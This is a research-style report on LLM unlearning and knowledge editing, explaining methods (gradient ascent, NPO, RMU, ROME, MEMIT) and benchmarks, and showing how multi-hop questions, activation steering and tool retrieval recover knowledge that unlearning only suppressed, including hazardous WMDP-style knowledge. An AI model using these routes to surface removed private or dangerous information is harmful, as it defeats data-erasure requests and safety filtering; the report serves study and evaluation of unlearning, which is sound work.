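# Indirect routes to unlearned knowledge: multi-step questions, other languages, code and tools

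## What is unlearning, and what is an indirect route around it?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. This report covers large language models, which pick up many facts while learning to predict text. After unlearning, a model should no longer supply a chosen part of what it learned, such as one person's private details, the contents of a novel or a body of hazardous science. Developers usually check this with a direct question, which asks for the fact in the form and language used for unlearning. An indirect route is any other way to get the same knowledge, such as a multi-step question, a question in another language, a chain of deductions, a piece of code or a web search that the model runs itself.

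Privacy law provided much of the early motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand erasure of their personal data, for instance when they withdraw consent, and Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe it as one source of a growing need for unlearning. Copyright is another motive, since language models can reproduce passages from books they trained on, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. A third motive is to remove dangerous knowledge. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways past the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the knowledge couldn't provide it even then.

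The obvious remedy, deleting the data and retraining, costs far too much to do on request for a large model. Requests also keep coming, and the developer can't always wait to handle them together. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks for removal under the GDPR, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. The developer has 30 days to act on each request, so it can't cover both with a single retraining. The developer also has to find the data first. Tracing all of it may be hopeless because, as Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU*, a model may have learned one fact from many documents.

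Retraining still defines the goal of unlearning. The full training data $D$ includes a forget set $F$, the examples whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set $R$, the examples whose knowledge should stay. A model trained only on $R$, called the retain-only model, shows what real ignorance of $F$ looks like. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data end with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the strict definition compares distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when it yields the same distribution of models as training on $R$, and approximate when a stated distance between the two distributions stays below a stated tolerance. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for this goal, but most of the literature uses it more loosely.

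*The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (*The Shining*, written by, Stephen King). A direct question names the subject and the relation and asks for the object, as in "Who wrote *The Shining*?" The question "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" has the same answer, but reaching it takes two facts, one linking Torrance to the book and one linking the book to King. Each fact used as a step is a hop, and a question that needs two or more hops is a multi-hop question. *The Unlearning Mirage* builds its tests around multi-hop questions because some models that fail the direct question still answer them. The difficulty is that a forget set is a finite list of texts, but the number of questions that depend on a fact is unlimited.

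### How the methods work

Most methods fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on an objective with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss is low when the model no longer gives the forget-set answers. The retain loss is low when the model still performs well on the retain set, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the model's other abilities, but the model then forgets less and often keeps some of the target knowledge. According to Ren and colleagues, the retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on retain examples or a penalty for next-word probabilities that drift from those of the original model. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

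Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Normal training lowers the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the true next word a low probability. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, but it has no built-in stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the updates can stay just as strong after the model has stopped giving the answer, so the weights keep changing until the output is gibberish.

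Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response and minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in the original model. Once the answer has become much less likely than it was, the ratio is close to zero and the push fades. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. For positive $\beta$, Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower.

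Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from chatbot training, trains a model to favor the better of two answers. For unlearning, the better answer is some version of "I don't know" and the worse one is the truth, as in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026). *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found the original DPO objective unstable and instead trained the model directly on a hundred phrasings of "I don't know". Both methods reward the model for declining to answer, which doesn't require removing the fact from its weights.

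Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li and colleagues, changes a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. At one chosen layer, RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, scaled up so that later layers can use little of what they receive. A retain term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. In practice, updating the weights of three layers was enough.

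Unlearning with task vectors needs no forget loss. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted material, subtract the original weights from the copy's to get the task vector, and then move the original weights some distance in the opposite direction. In their test, this cut the toxic share of a GPT-2 model's output from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. Specific facts look harder to remove. When Lee and colleagues tried the method on news articles, the model answered questions about them as well as before.

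### The test sets

Four collections of questions recur in the experiments, and they differ in whether a retain-only model is available for comparison.

TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers on each. A model is first fine-tuned on all 200 and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because these people weren't in any model's original training data, a retain-only model can be made by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the other authors, which takes little compute. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats that as equivalent to retraining from scratch. TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model using a "truth ratio", which is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every forget-set question in both models and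 test statistically whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. With only two authors to forget, none of their four methods passed. With larger forget sets, some of the unlearned models passed, but by then they had lost so much else that they were unusable.

MUSE uses longer texts, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Lee and colleagues started from models that had not trained on either, so here too a retain-only model exists. They score answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. On questions about the news articles to be forgotten, the model trained on everything scored 63.9. The retain-only model still scored 33.1, because a plausible guess shares some words with the correct answer. A low score doesn't always mean that unlearning succeeded. Plain gradient ascent scored 0 on these questions, but it also scored 0 on the articles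 it was meant to keep, so it had damaged the model more broadly. Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on the retain set scored 50.2. Comparing that score with zero would overstate how much the model kept, since the retain-only model's score is the right baseline. The model is 17 points above that baseline, out of an original gap of 31. This is the residual access through the direct route, meaning how much of the removed knowledge the route still yields compared with the retain-only model.

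RWKU uses 13,131 questions and other prompts to test whether models have forgotten 200 real and very famous people, including Stephen King. The models already know these people from their original training, which makes the task more realistic than TOFU's. Jin and colleagues supply only the name of each target, without any forget or retain texts.

WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues report that the unlearning method RMU lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

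Neither RWKU nor WMDP comes with a retain-only model (one trained without the data to be forgotten), and Yoon and colleagues conclude that both benchmarks measure how well a method suppresses knowledge. An experimenter can still use either benchmark to show that an indirect route elicits more knowledge than the direct question does, but not to find out how a model that never learned it would score on that route.

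### Suppressed, re-derived or reacquired

If an indirect question gets the answer, the unlearning may have failed, but there are other explanations. A hypothetical example shows how they differ.

Ada Quill is a novelist who was born in Valparaíso and wrote *The Copper Almanac*. A developer has made a model unlearn one fact about her, (Ada Quill, born in, Valparaíso), and left the rest of her biography in the retain set. The model now replies that it does not know when asked where Ada Quill was born.

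Someone then asks for the birthplace of the author of *The Copper Almanac*, and the model answers Valparaíso. If it could not have inferred the city from other information, the fact must still have been in the weights. Unlearning had only trained the model not to give it when a question named Quill. This is called suppression, where the knowledge remains in the weights but the model no longer gives it in answer to some questions. Erasure means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge in any usable form. Methods aimed at erasure can end in suppression, as Xiang and colleagues showed directly. They took models that had unlearned TOFU authors and shifted the models' activations along one fixed direction while they answered. Without further training, this recovered about half of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

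Suppose the developer's method did erase the fact. The retain set also includes the facts that Quill has a twin brother, Tomas, and that Tomas was born in Valparaíso. A model with no trace of the deleted triple can still infer Quill's birthplace from these two facts, since twins are nearly always born in the same place. This is re-derivation, working out removed knowledge from other knowledge the model still has. A retain-only model could do it too, so by the strict definition the unlearning has succeeded. If Quill had asked for the removal, she might not consider it a success, and people disagree about what should count as forgotten in such a case.

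Third, the model may look the answer up. Many language models now run as agents, which can call tools, read the results and act over several steps. An agent with a search tool could find Quill's birthplace on her publisher's website, or in notes it saved from an earlier conversation. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats weights, stored memory and tools as separate channels, each of which can hold or deliver the fact. Getting removed knowledge back from outside the weights is reacquisition, and it can happen however thoroughly the developer has removed the knowledge from them.

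Retrieval, suppressed knowledge and re-derivation look the same from the outside, because in each case the model says "Valparaíso". Turning off search and stored memory is an easy check for retrieval, since the answer disappears if the model was fetching it. If the model still answers correctly, the next step is to ask the retain-only model the same question. If the retain-only model fails and the unlearned one succeeds, over enough facts to rule out lucky guesses, the knowledge was suppressed. If both succeed, re-derivation is possible, but the unlearned model might also still hold the suppressed fact, and this test can't show which one produced the answer.

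Telling these causes apart matters because each needs a different remedy. Suppression is a fault in the unlearning, and a better method might fix it, as might a forget set with more phrasings, languages and kinds of question. How urgent that is depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while a filter on harmful knowledge may only need to control the model's output. A better algorithm doesn't help against re-derivation, since even a model retrained from scratch could still deduce the answer. The developer would have to either add Tomas's birthplace to the forget set, deleting a fact nobody asked to remove, or accept that the answer can be worked out. Reacquisition has to be addressed outside the weights, by deleting stored notes and limiting what the agent may search for. A developer who mistakes re-derivation for suppression and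 keeps strengthening the forget loss will probably damage mostly facts that the model was supposed to keep.

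## What happens to related facts when one fact in a model is changed?

Researchers in knowledge editing, a neighboring field, tested models with multi-step questions before unlearning researchers did. Knowledge editing replaces a fact instead of removing it, usually to keep a model up to date without retraining. An edit keeps the subject and relation of a triple and changes the object, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). Other answers should then change too, including the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Since 2023, they have repeatedly found that an edited model can answer the direct question correctly and still get many questions that depend on the edited fact wrong.

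Three editing methods recur in these experiments. ROME (rank-one model editing) treats a weight matrix $W$ in one layer as a lookup table. When the model reads the subject's name, a vector $k_*$ goes in as the key, and the vector that comes out carries facts about the subject. ROME finds an output $v_*$ that would make the model give the new object, then changes $W$ just enough to map $k_*$ to $v_*$. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the update in a form equivalent to

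$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, but a question that produces a different key may not trigger the edit. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more targeted one.

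### Six tests around one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" to this field, along with a benchmark called RippleEdits. Its running example adds a made-up sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the facts about the musician Prince. The paper uses six criteria to specify which facts should change after an edit and which should stay the same.

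| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince, because the relation is symmetric |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, has the same new sibling |
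| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The benchmark's subsets add up to 4,000 edits, although the abstract gives the total as 5,000. Half are real facts recently added to Wikidata, a public database of triples. The rest are deliberately false, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about subjects with heavily read Wikipedia pages. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions on average, depending on the subset, all within two hops of the edited fact.

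Cohen and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, though not every method to every model. They scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. A low score therefore can't be explained by a failed edit or by a model that never knew the related facts. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. The new fact nearly always carried over to an alias of the subject, but the edits met the other criteria much less reliably. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization reached 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more related facts to update. The edits also damaged unrelated facts. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, so the edited model answered most questions about such facts incorrectly.

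Cohen and colleagues got the best results without changing the weights. They put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asked the test question. On the random subset, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 82.5% with this method, compared with 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3 scored between 77.7% and 90.3% with the same prompt. This is probably because a model can combine a statement in its prompt with the information stored in its weights, none of which has been overwritten, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

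Each method is scored only on the edits it managed to make, so comparing these averages requires care. When *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to another kind of model, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the first check, and the paper warns against comparing scores over such different subsets. I put little weight on differences of a few points, but different subsets are much less likely to explain a gap of 34 points.

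Newer editing methods still change the target fact much more reliably than the facts that depend on it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing methods on Llama 3 8B. Direct success was between 94.5% and 99.2%, while logical generalization was between 53.8% and 63.1%, even though the methods had also received related facts to edit. The paper's own method, which plans the changes to the edited fact and its neighbors together and declines a few edits that look too risky, reached 72.1% on logical generalization. In a separate analysis of five editors on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

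### Longer chains

RippleEdits stops at two hops, while *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions built from chains of two to four facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. One chain runs from the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, to his employer, Pixar, to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. Two invented edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The edited model should then answer "Beijing" when asked for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. To do so, it has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

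Zhong and colleagues built the benchmark by sampling chains from Wikidata, using 37 common relations and well-known subjects. They dropped every chain containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall, had ChatGPT write three versions of each question, and replaced one or more objects with others of the same kind. This produced 9,218 chains with invented edits. Another 1,868 use real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. A model gets credit for a chain if it answers any of the three versions correctly.

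The table shows GPT-J's results, in percent, on a subset of 3,000 invented cases. The last column shows results with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is instructed to write out its steps before answering.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
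| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model could state every fact in 91.3% of the chains but could answer the multi-step question in only 7.0%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the methods "hard code" new facts without integrating them into the rest of the model's knowledge. Writing out the steps helped most with ROME, presumably because each step makes part of the problem more like a direct question.

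Before any editing (first row), GPT-J could recall every fact in every chain, yet it still failed about 60% of the multi-hop questions. Failure on such a question is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing. This matters for unlearning research because researchers now reuse MQuAKE's facts there.

*DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits belonging to other questions had made 998 of the benchmark's 3,000 reference answers wrong, and Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024. The errors affect tests that apply many questions' edits together, but not the results in the table, which come from editing for one question at a time.

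Long chains also expose a weakness in the "Imagine that" prompt, which states the new fact without showing which other facts the model should connect it with, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *RippleCoT*. Vicuna-7B scored 20.6% on the invented MQuAKE edits with the simple prompt and 87.3% when the prompt also contained five worked examples. Those examples came from MQuAKE, so some of the gain may reflect practice with the format.

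### Why some facts move and others stay

Logic says which facts ought to change together, but training adjusts weights, and two logically related facts needn't depend on the same ones. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this idea using gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how changing each weight would raise or lower it. For a fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, with questions $q$ and answers $a$, they compute

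$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

A first-order approximation shows why this might matter. Write $g_x$ and $g_y$ for the two gradients. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_x$ changes the probability of $a_y$ by about

$$\Delta P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx \eta\, g_x \cdot g_y = \eta\, \lVert g_x\rVert\, \lVert g_y\rVert\, \text{GradSim}(x,y)$$

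$y$ hardly changes if the similarity is near zero, however closely it follows from $x$, but changes along with $x$ if the similarity is high, even where it logically shouldn't. The similarity is only a rough guide for ROME and MEMIT, because they don't take plain gradient steps.

In experiments with both methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, Qin and colleagues found that ripple effects succeeded more often where GradSim was higher, with correlations up to 0.85. GradSim also helps explain some failures. After an edit making Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the statement and its negation had very similar gradients and the edit raised both. When asked what language he speaks, a model might also output "Syria" instead of "Arabic". In a Chinese-English model, gradients for the same fact in the two languages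 had almost no similarity, and edits in one language transferred poorly to the other.

It is less clear how well GradSim predicts changes in facts that have no logical link to the edit. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on three models and five editors, using 1,000 pairs of facts per model from many domains. They measured how far an edit to one fact shifted the model's output on the other, whether or not the shift was an improvement. GradSim's rank correlation with the size of the shift was between 0.31 and 0.69. A simpler measure, the similarity of the two facts' activations at one middle layer, did better, at 0.70 to 0.92. So an edit does change the model's output on unrelated facts, and their overlap with the edited fact inside the model is a fair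 predictor of which ones change. Both studies are correlational, so neither shows that the overlap causes the change.

Whether a model uses an edited fact in a multi-step question also depends on the fact's position in the chain. He et al. used ROME on GPT-J to edit one fact in each of several hundred two-hop MQuAKE questions. With the edit in layer 5, the model answered 28.3% of the questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 3.9% when it was the second. With the edit in layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%. They explain this using earlier evidence that models identify the linking entity in early layers and look up the next fact in later ones. Suppose an edit in an early layer moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and someone asks which country the world's tallest building is in. By the time the model has worked out which building that is, it may already have passed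 the layer with the new location.

Writing the same edit into six layers raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but cut the score for leaving neighboring facts unchanged from 76.3 to 17.0.

### Edits that the model skips

Another way to edit a model is to store new facts outside it. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed alongside MQuAKE, splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each, and checks whether the most similar stored edit contradicts the answer. With GPT-J, it correctly answered 38.9% of the multi-hop questions, about twice as many as the best method that edits weights.

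This only works if the smaller questions match the stored edits. When they don't, the model can miss an edit, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call edit skipping in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*. For example, if the memory holds a new fact about who is president of the United States and someone asks where the First Lady was born, the model may first generate the question "Who is the First Lady?" and answer it from its weights. The lookup can then miss the edit because none of the smaller questions is about who the president is. Steps can also be too fine. One stored edit put Los Angeles in Asia, but the model bypassed it by generating a question about which state the city was in.

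Their remedy searches the memory before splitting the question, then uses the question associated with a promising edit to guide the split. On a version of MQuAKE without the conflicting answers, Llama 3 8B reached 65.3%, compared with 48.2% for the best earlier memory method they tested. Accuracy fell to 43.4% without guidance from stored facts, so how the model splits a question seems to be a large part of the problem. These results concern outside memory and don't explain why weight edits fail. But a filter that compares questions with a list of forbidden facts could miss an indirect question for the same reason.

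### From replacing a fact to removing one

Researchers now widely use editing methods as baselines for unlearning, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) treats unlearning as an edit in which the new answer is a refusal, and tests ROME, MEMIT and three other editing methods for this purpose.

A refusal, however, doesn't imply other facts that can be checked. If an edit moves the birthplace of Ada Quill, the fictional novelist from earlier, from Valparaíso to Lisbon, the model should now say that she was born in Portugal. If a developer removes her birthplace instead, the deleted triple doesn't determine what the model should say about her country of birth. The model might still legitimately know from other texts that she was born in Chile. Where a retain-only model exists, its answer can settle the question.

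The failure rate on an editing benchmark includes errors that may not be leaks, so it can't be used as a leak rate for unlearning. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers given by LLaMA after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, and produced another wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. All three count as editing failures, but for unlearning only the old answer is a clear leak, and declining may be what the developer wanted. Some editing research looks for leaks directly. For example, *ThinkEval* (2025) builds a graph of facts around an edit and asks the model a sequence of questions that follows the graph.

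A change to a model can be too narrow and too broad at once. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) defined ripple effects broadly, as any unintended change to related knowledge. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B with 352,961 multiple-choice questions, ordered by how close each topic was to the biosecurity topics the methods targeted. Accuracy fell most near the targets and, for nearly all the methods, recovered with distance. But it fell much less on the nearest topics than on the original WMDP questions, even where a new question covered the same topic in different words. Closeness here means similarity of subject matter, so the result can't show whether the model can still make a particular deduction.

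The gradient argument should also apply to unlearning, at least by gradient ascent, which takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction. Lowering the probability of one answer should also lower the probability of other answers with similar gradients, including some that the developer wanted to keep. A fact that reveals the answer could remain in the model if its gradient is different. Qin and colleagues tested only edits, so this is still a prediction for unlearning.

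Editing research offers less help with the facts that imply a given fact, because an editor starts from the new fact and works out what follows from it. A developer removing a fact also has to find the facts that imply it. For Quill's birthplace, these are the two facts about her twin, Tomas. An edit changing her birthplace to Lisbon can pass the direct test with those facts in place, even though they suggest she was born elsewhere. After a removal, they still reveal her birthplace, and the request to forget it doesn't specify which of the two to remove.

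## Do questions that take several steps still reach an unlearned fact?

Multi-step questions often still reach an unlearned fact. Two groups of researchers found that unlearned models answered a larger share of multi-step questions than of direct ones, sometimes much larger. A third group tried a wider range of questions and got mixed results. With some unlearning methods, models forgot less when tested through indirect questions, and with others they forgot more. In all three studies, models could get some answers right by guessing, which makes some of the leakage hard to interpret.

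A multi-hop question can use the unlearned fact as a step or ask for it as the answer. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Elon Musk runs Tesla. The question "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" uses that fact as a step, but its answer, Pretoria, is a different fact. A model that replies "Pretoria" hasn't mentioned Musk and may have reached the answer without knowing who runs Tesla. Now suppose the developer removes everything about Stephen King. If someone asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, a model that replies "Stephen King" has revealed the unlearned knowledge.

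### When the unlearned fact is a step

In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe was the first test of multi-hop unlearning. They used the original, unedited facts from MQuAKE, a knowledge-editing benchmark. Their largest forget set contained a tenth of the single facts. They expected the model to lose the answer to any multi-hop question that used a fact from the forget set. These questions averaged 2.3 hops, and usually only one of the facts involved was unlearned. They concede that people may disagree about how many hops should be forgotten, since facts are so interconnected that the forgetting could spread a long way.

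In the main experiment, they unlearned 523 facts from Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO each badly damaged both models when used alone. After NPO, for example, Llama's accuracy on direct questions was 11.0% for the unlearned facts and only 14.1% for facts it should have kept. Further training on retained facts prevented this damage. The table shows results for NPO with this added training. Scores are probing accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the model's top prediction is the correct answer.

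| Model | Direct, forget set | Multi-hop, forget set | Direct, retain set | Multi-hop, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama, after NPO | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Phi, original | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
| Phi, after NPO | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |

Even when asked directly, Llama still ranked the right answer first for two thirds of the facts it was meant to forget, because Choi and colleagues gave the forget loss only a tenth of the total weight to avoid damaging the model. So the 90.0% doesn't show that multi-hop questions get around an otherwise successful removal.

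But incomplete forgetting can't explain the whole result. If Llama needed the unlearned fact for every multi-hop question, and could use it only when it could also state it directly, its multi-hop accuracy should have been around 67% or lower. The mismatch is larger for Phi, which answered 36.6% of the direct questions and 88.5% of the multi-hop ones correctly. Either the models could use facts they no longer gave directly, or many of the multi-hop questions didn't require those facts.

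Phi's multi-hop accuracy rose during unlearning, probably because of the retain training, since its accuracy on retained multi-hop questions rose by a similar amount. The retained questions can therefore serve as a control. On Llama, direct accuracy fell by 32.4 points for forget-set facts and by 4.5 for retained ones, so about 28 points of the loss were specific to the forget set. The same subtraction gives 38 points for Phi. For multi-hop questions, it gives about 5 points for Llama and less than 2 for Phi, so by this measure unlearning barely affected them.

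Probing accuracy can also overstate how well a model answers in writing. The original Llama ranked the right answer first for 98.1% of the multi-hop questions in the forget set, but its written answers scored only 29.2 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers. NPO left that score almost unchanged at 29.1, but lowered the score on direct questions from 58.1 to 51.2.

Enlarging the forget set to 1,046 facts lowered Llama's multi-hop accuracy further, to 79.6%. But accuracy on retained multi-hop questions also fell, to 84.1%, and Choi and colleagues suspect the model was losing knowledge in general.

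### Splitting the question and declining

Their remedy, MUNCH, leaves the unlearned model as it is and adds a check before the answer goes out. GPT-4o first splits the question into simple ones, such as "Who is the founder of Microsoft?" followed by "Who is the ex-wife of that person?" The original model, from before unlearning, answers them in order. The unlearned model then scores each answer $\hat a_i$ by how unlikely it finds it:

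$$u_i = -\log \pi_{\text{unlearned}}(\hat a_i \mid q_i)$$

If any $u_i$ exceeds a threshold, MUNCH replies with something like "I don't know". Otherwise it returns the last answer in the chain. To save computation, it keeps a searchable list of the forget-set facts and skips the scoring when a subquestion closely matches one.

This works because splitting turns an indirect question into direct ones, which unlearning affects most. On Llama after NPO, the prediction loss was 8.8 for direct forget-set facts and 2.9 for retained ones, so a threshold can separate them fairly well. For whole multi-hop questions, the losses were closer together, at 5.6 and 3.6.

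With MUNCH added, Llama's multi-hop accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 7.4% on the forget set and from 95.4% to 86.2% on retained questions. Phi's dropped from 88.5% to 10.8% on the forget set and from 90.2% to 76.8% on retained questions. The models therefore decline so often that they also withhold a fair number of answers they should still give. The forget-set results may also be slightly too favorable, because Choi and colleagues used the forget set to help choose the threshold and did not reserve part of it for testing.

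MUNCH needs to run the original model, which still holds the unlearned knowledge, alongside the unlearned one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't erase multi-hop knowledge from the weights. That is unlikely to satisfy someone who has asked for their personal data to be deleted, particularly as the system also stores a list of the facts meant to be unlearned. And if GPT-4o splits a question in a way that skips the unlearned fact, MUNCH may have nothing to flag. Memory-based editing systems can miss an edit for the same reason.

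### When the unlearned fact is the answer

Shah and colleagues mostly asked for the unlearned person or fact itself. They also wanted questions about things the model had known, so they built a graph of its knowledge before unlearning. Starting from a name such as Stephen King, they asked the model varied questions about him and used a language model to break the replies into triples. They then repeated the process for the people, books and places that had come up. Each round added 80% as many new items as the one before, which kept the graph to about 58, 104 and 141 items over three rounds. The model itself judged which facts were relevant to King and whether two names meant the same person.

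The method turns paths through this graph into questions, such as the one about Jack Torrance. Because the facts come from the model itself, the tester doesn't need a prepared question set, and the method can reach facts a human author might not think of. It works less well on expert subjects, where models give inconsistent replies when prompted for facts.

Shah and colleagues compared 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning two of RWKU's 200 famous people at a time and averaging three runs. Nine were versions of gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone, with training on retained text, and with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The other three were task vectors, ULD and in-context unlearning. ULD trains a second model on the forget set and subtracts its next-word scores from the main model's. In-context unlearning only adds a statement to the prompt that the model no longer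 knows the person.

Averaged over the 12, accuracy after unlearning was 20.1% for one hop, 27.0% for two and 33.9% for three. The original model's accuracy fell with more hops, from 98.6% to 97.2% to 84.1%, so the raw scores understate the trend. Dividing each score by the original model's score gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. The same calculation gives similar results for the other models and for TOFU's fictitious authors.

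| Model and test set | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RWKU | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| Granite-3.2-8B, RWKU | 20% | 28% | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini, RWKU | 25% | 33% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU | 22% | 31% | 43% |

With Llama on RWKU, all 12 methods left more correct answers at two hops than at one, and more again at three. ULD did best, with 11% of answers surviving at one hop and 33% at three. Task vectors did worst, with 29% and 64%. Methods that did well on RWKU's own questions also tended to do well on these, so a better method helps with indirect questions, but even the best one left more correct answers as the number of hops grew.

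In-context unlearning leaves the weights unchanged, so all of the person's facts are still there. Accuracy still rose with the number of hops, from 14.7% to 28.5%, so an instruction to feign ignorance can produce this pattern without any erasure. The methods that do change weights produced much the same pattern, which is consistent with suppression rather than erasure but doesn't prove it.

After unlearning, the models correctly answered 20.1% of direct questions about the target and 61.7% of questions about facts one step away, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is. If a two-hop question needed one fact of each kind, and the losses were independent, accuracy would be about 12%, but it was 27.0%. The losses probably aren't independent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the models often reached the answer without chaining together facts they could still state. Shah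 and colleagues think that multi-hop questions use parts of the network that unlearning mostly leaves alone.

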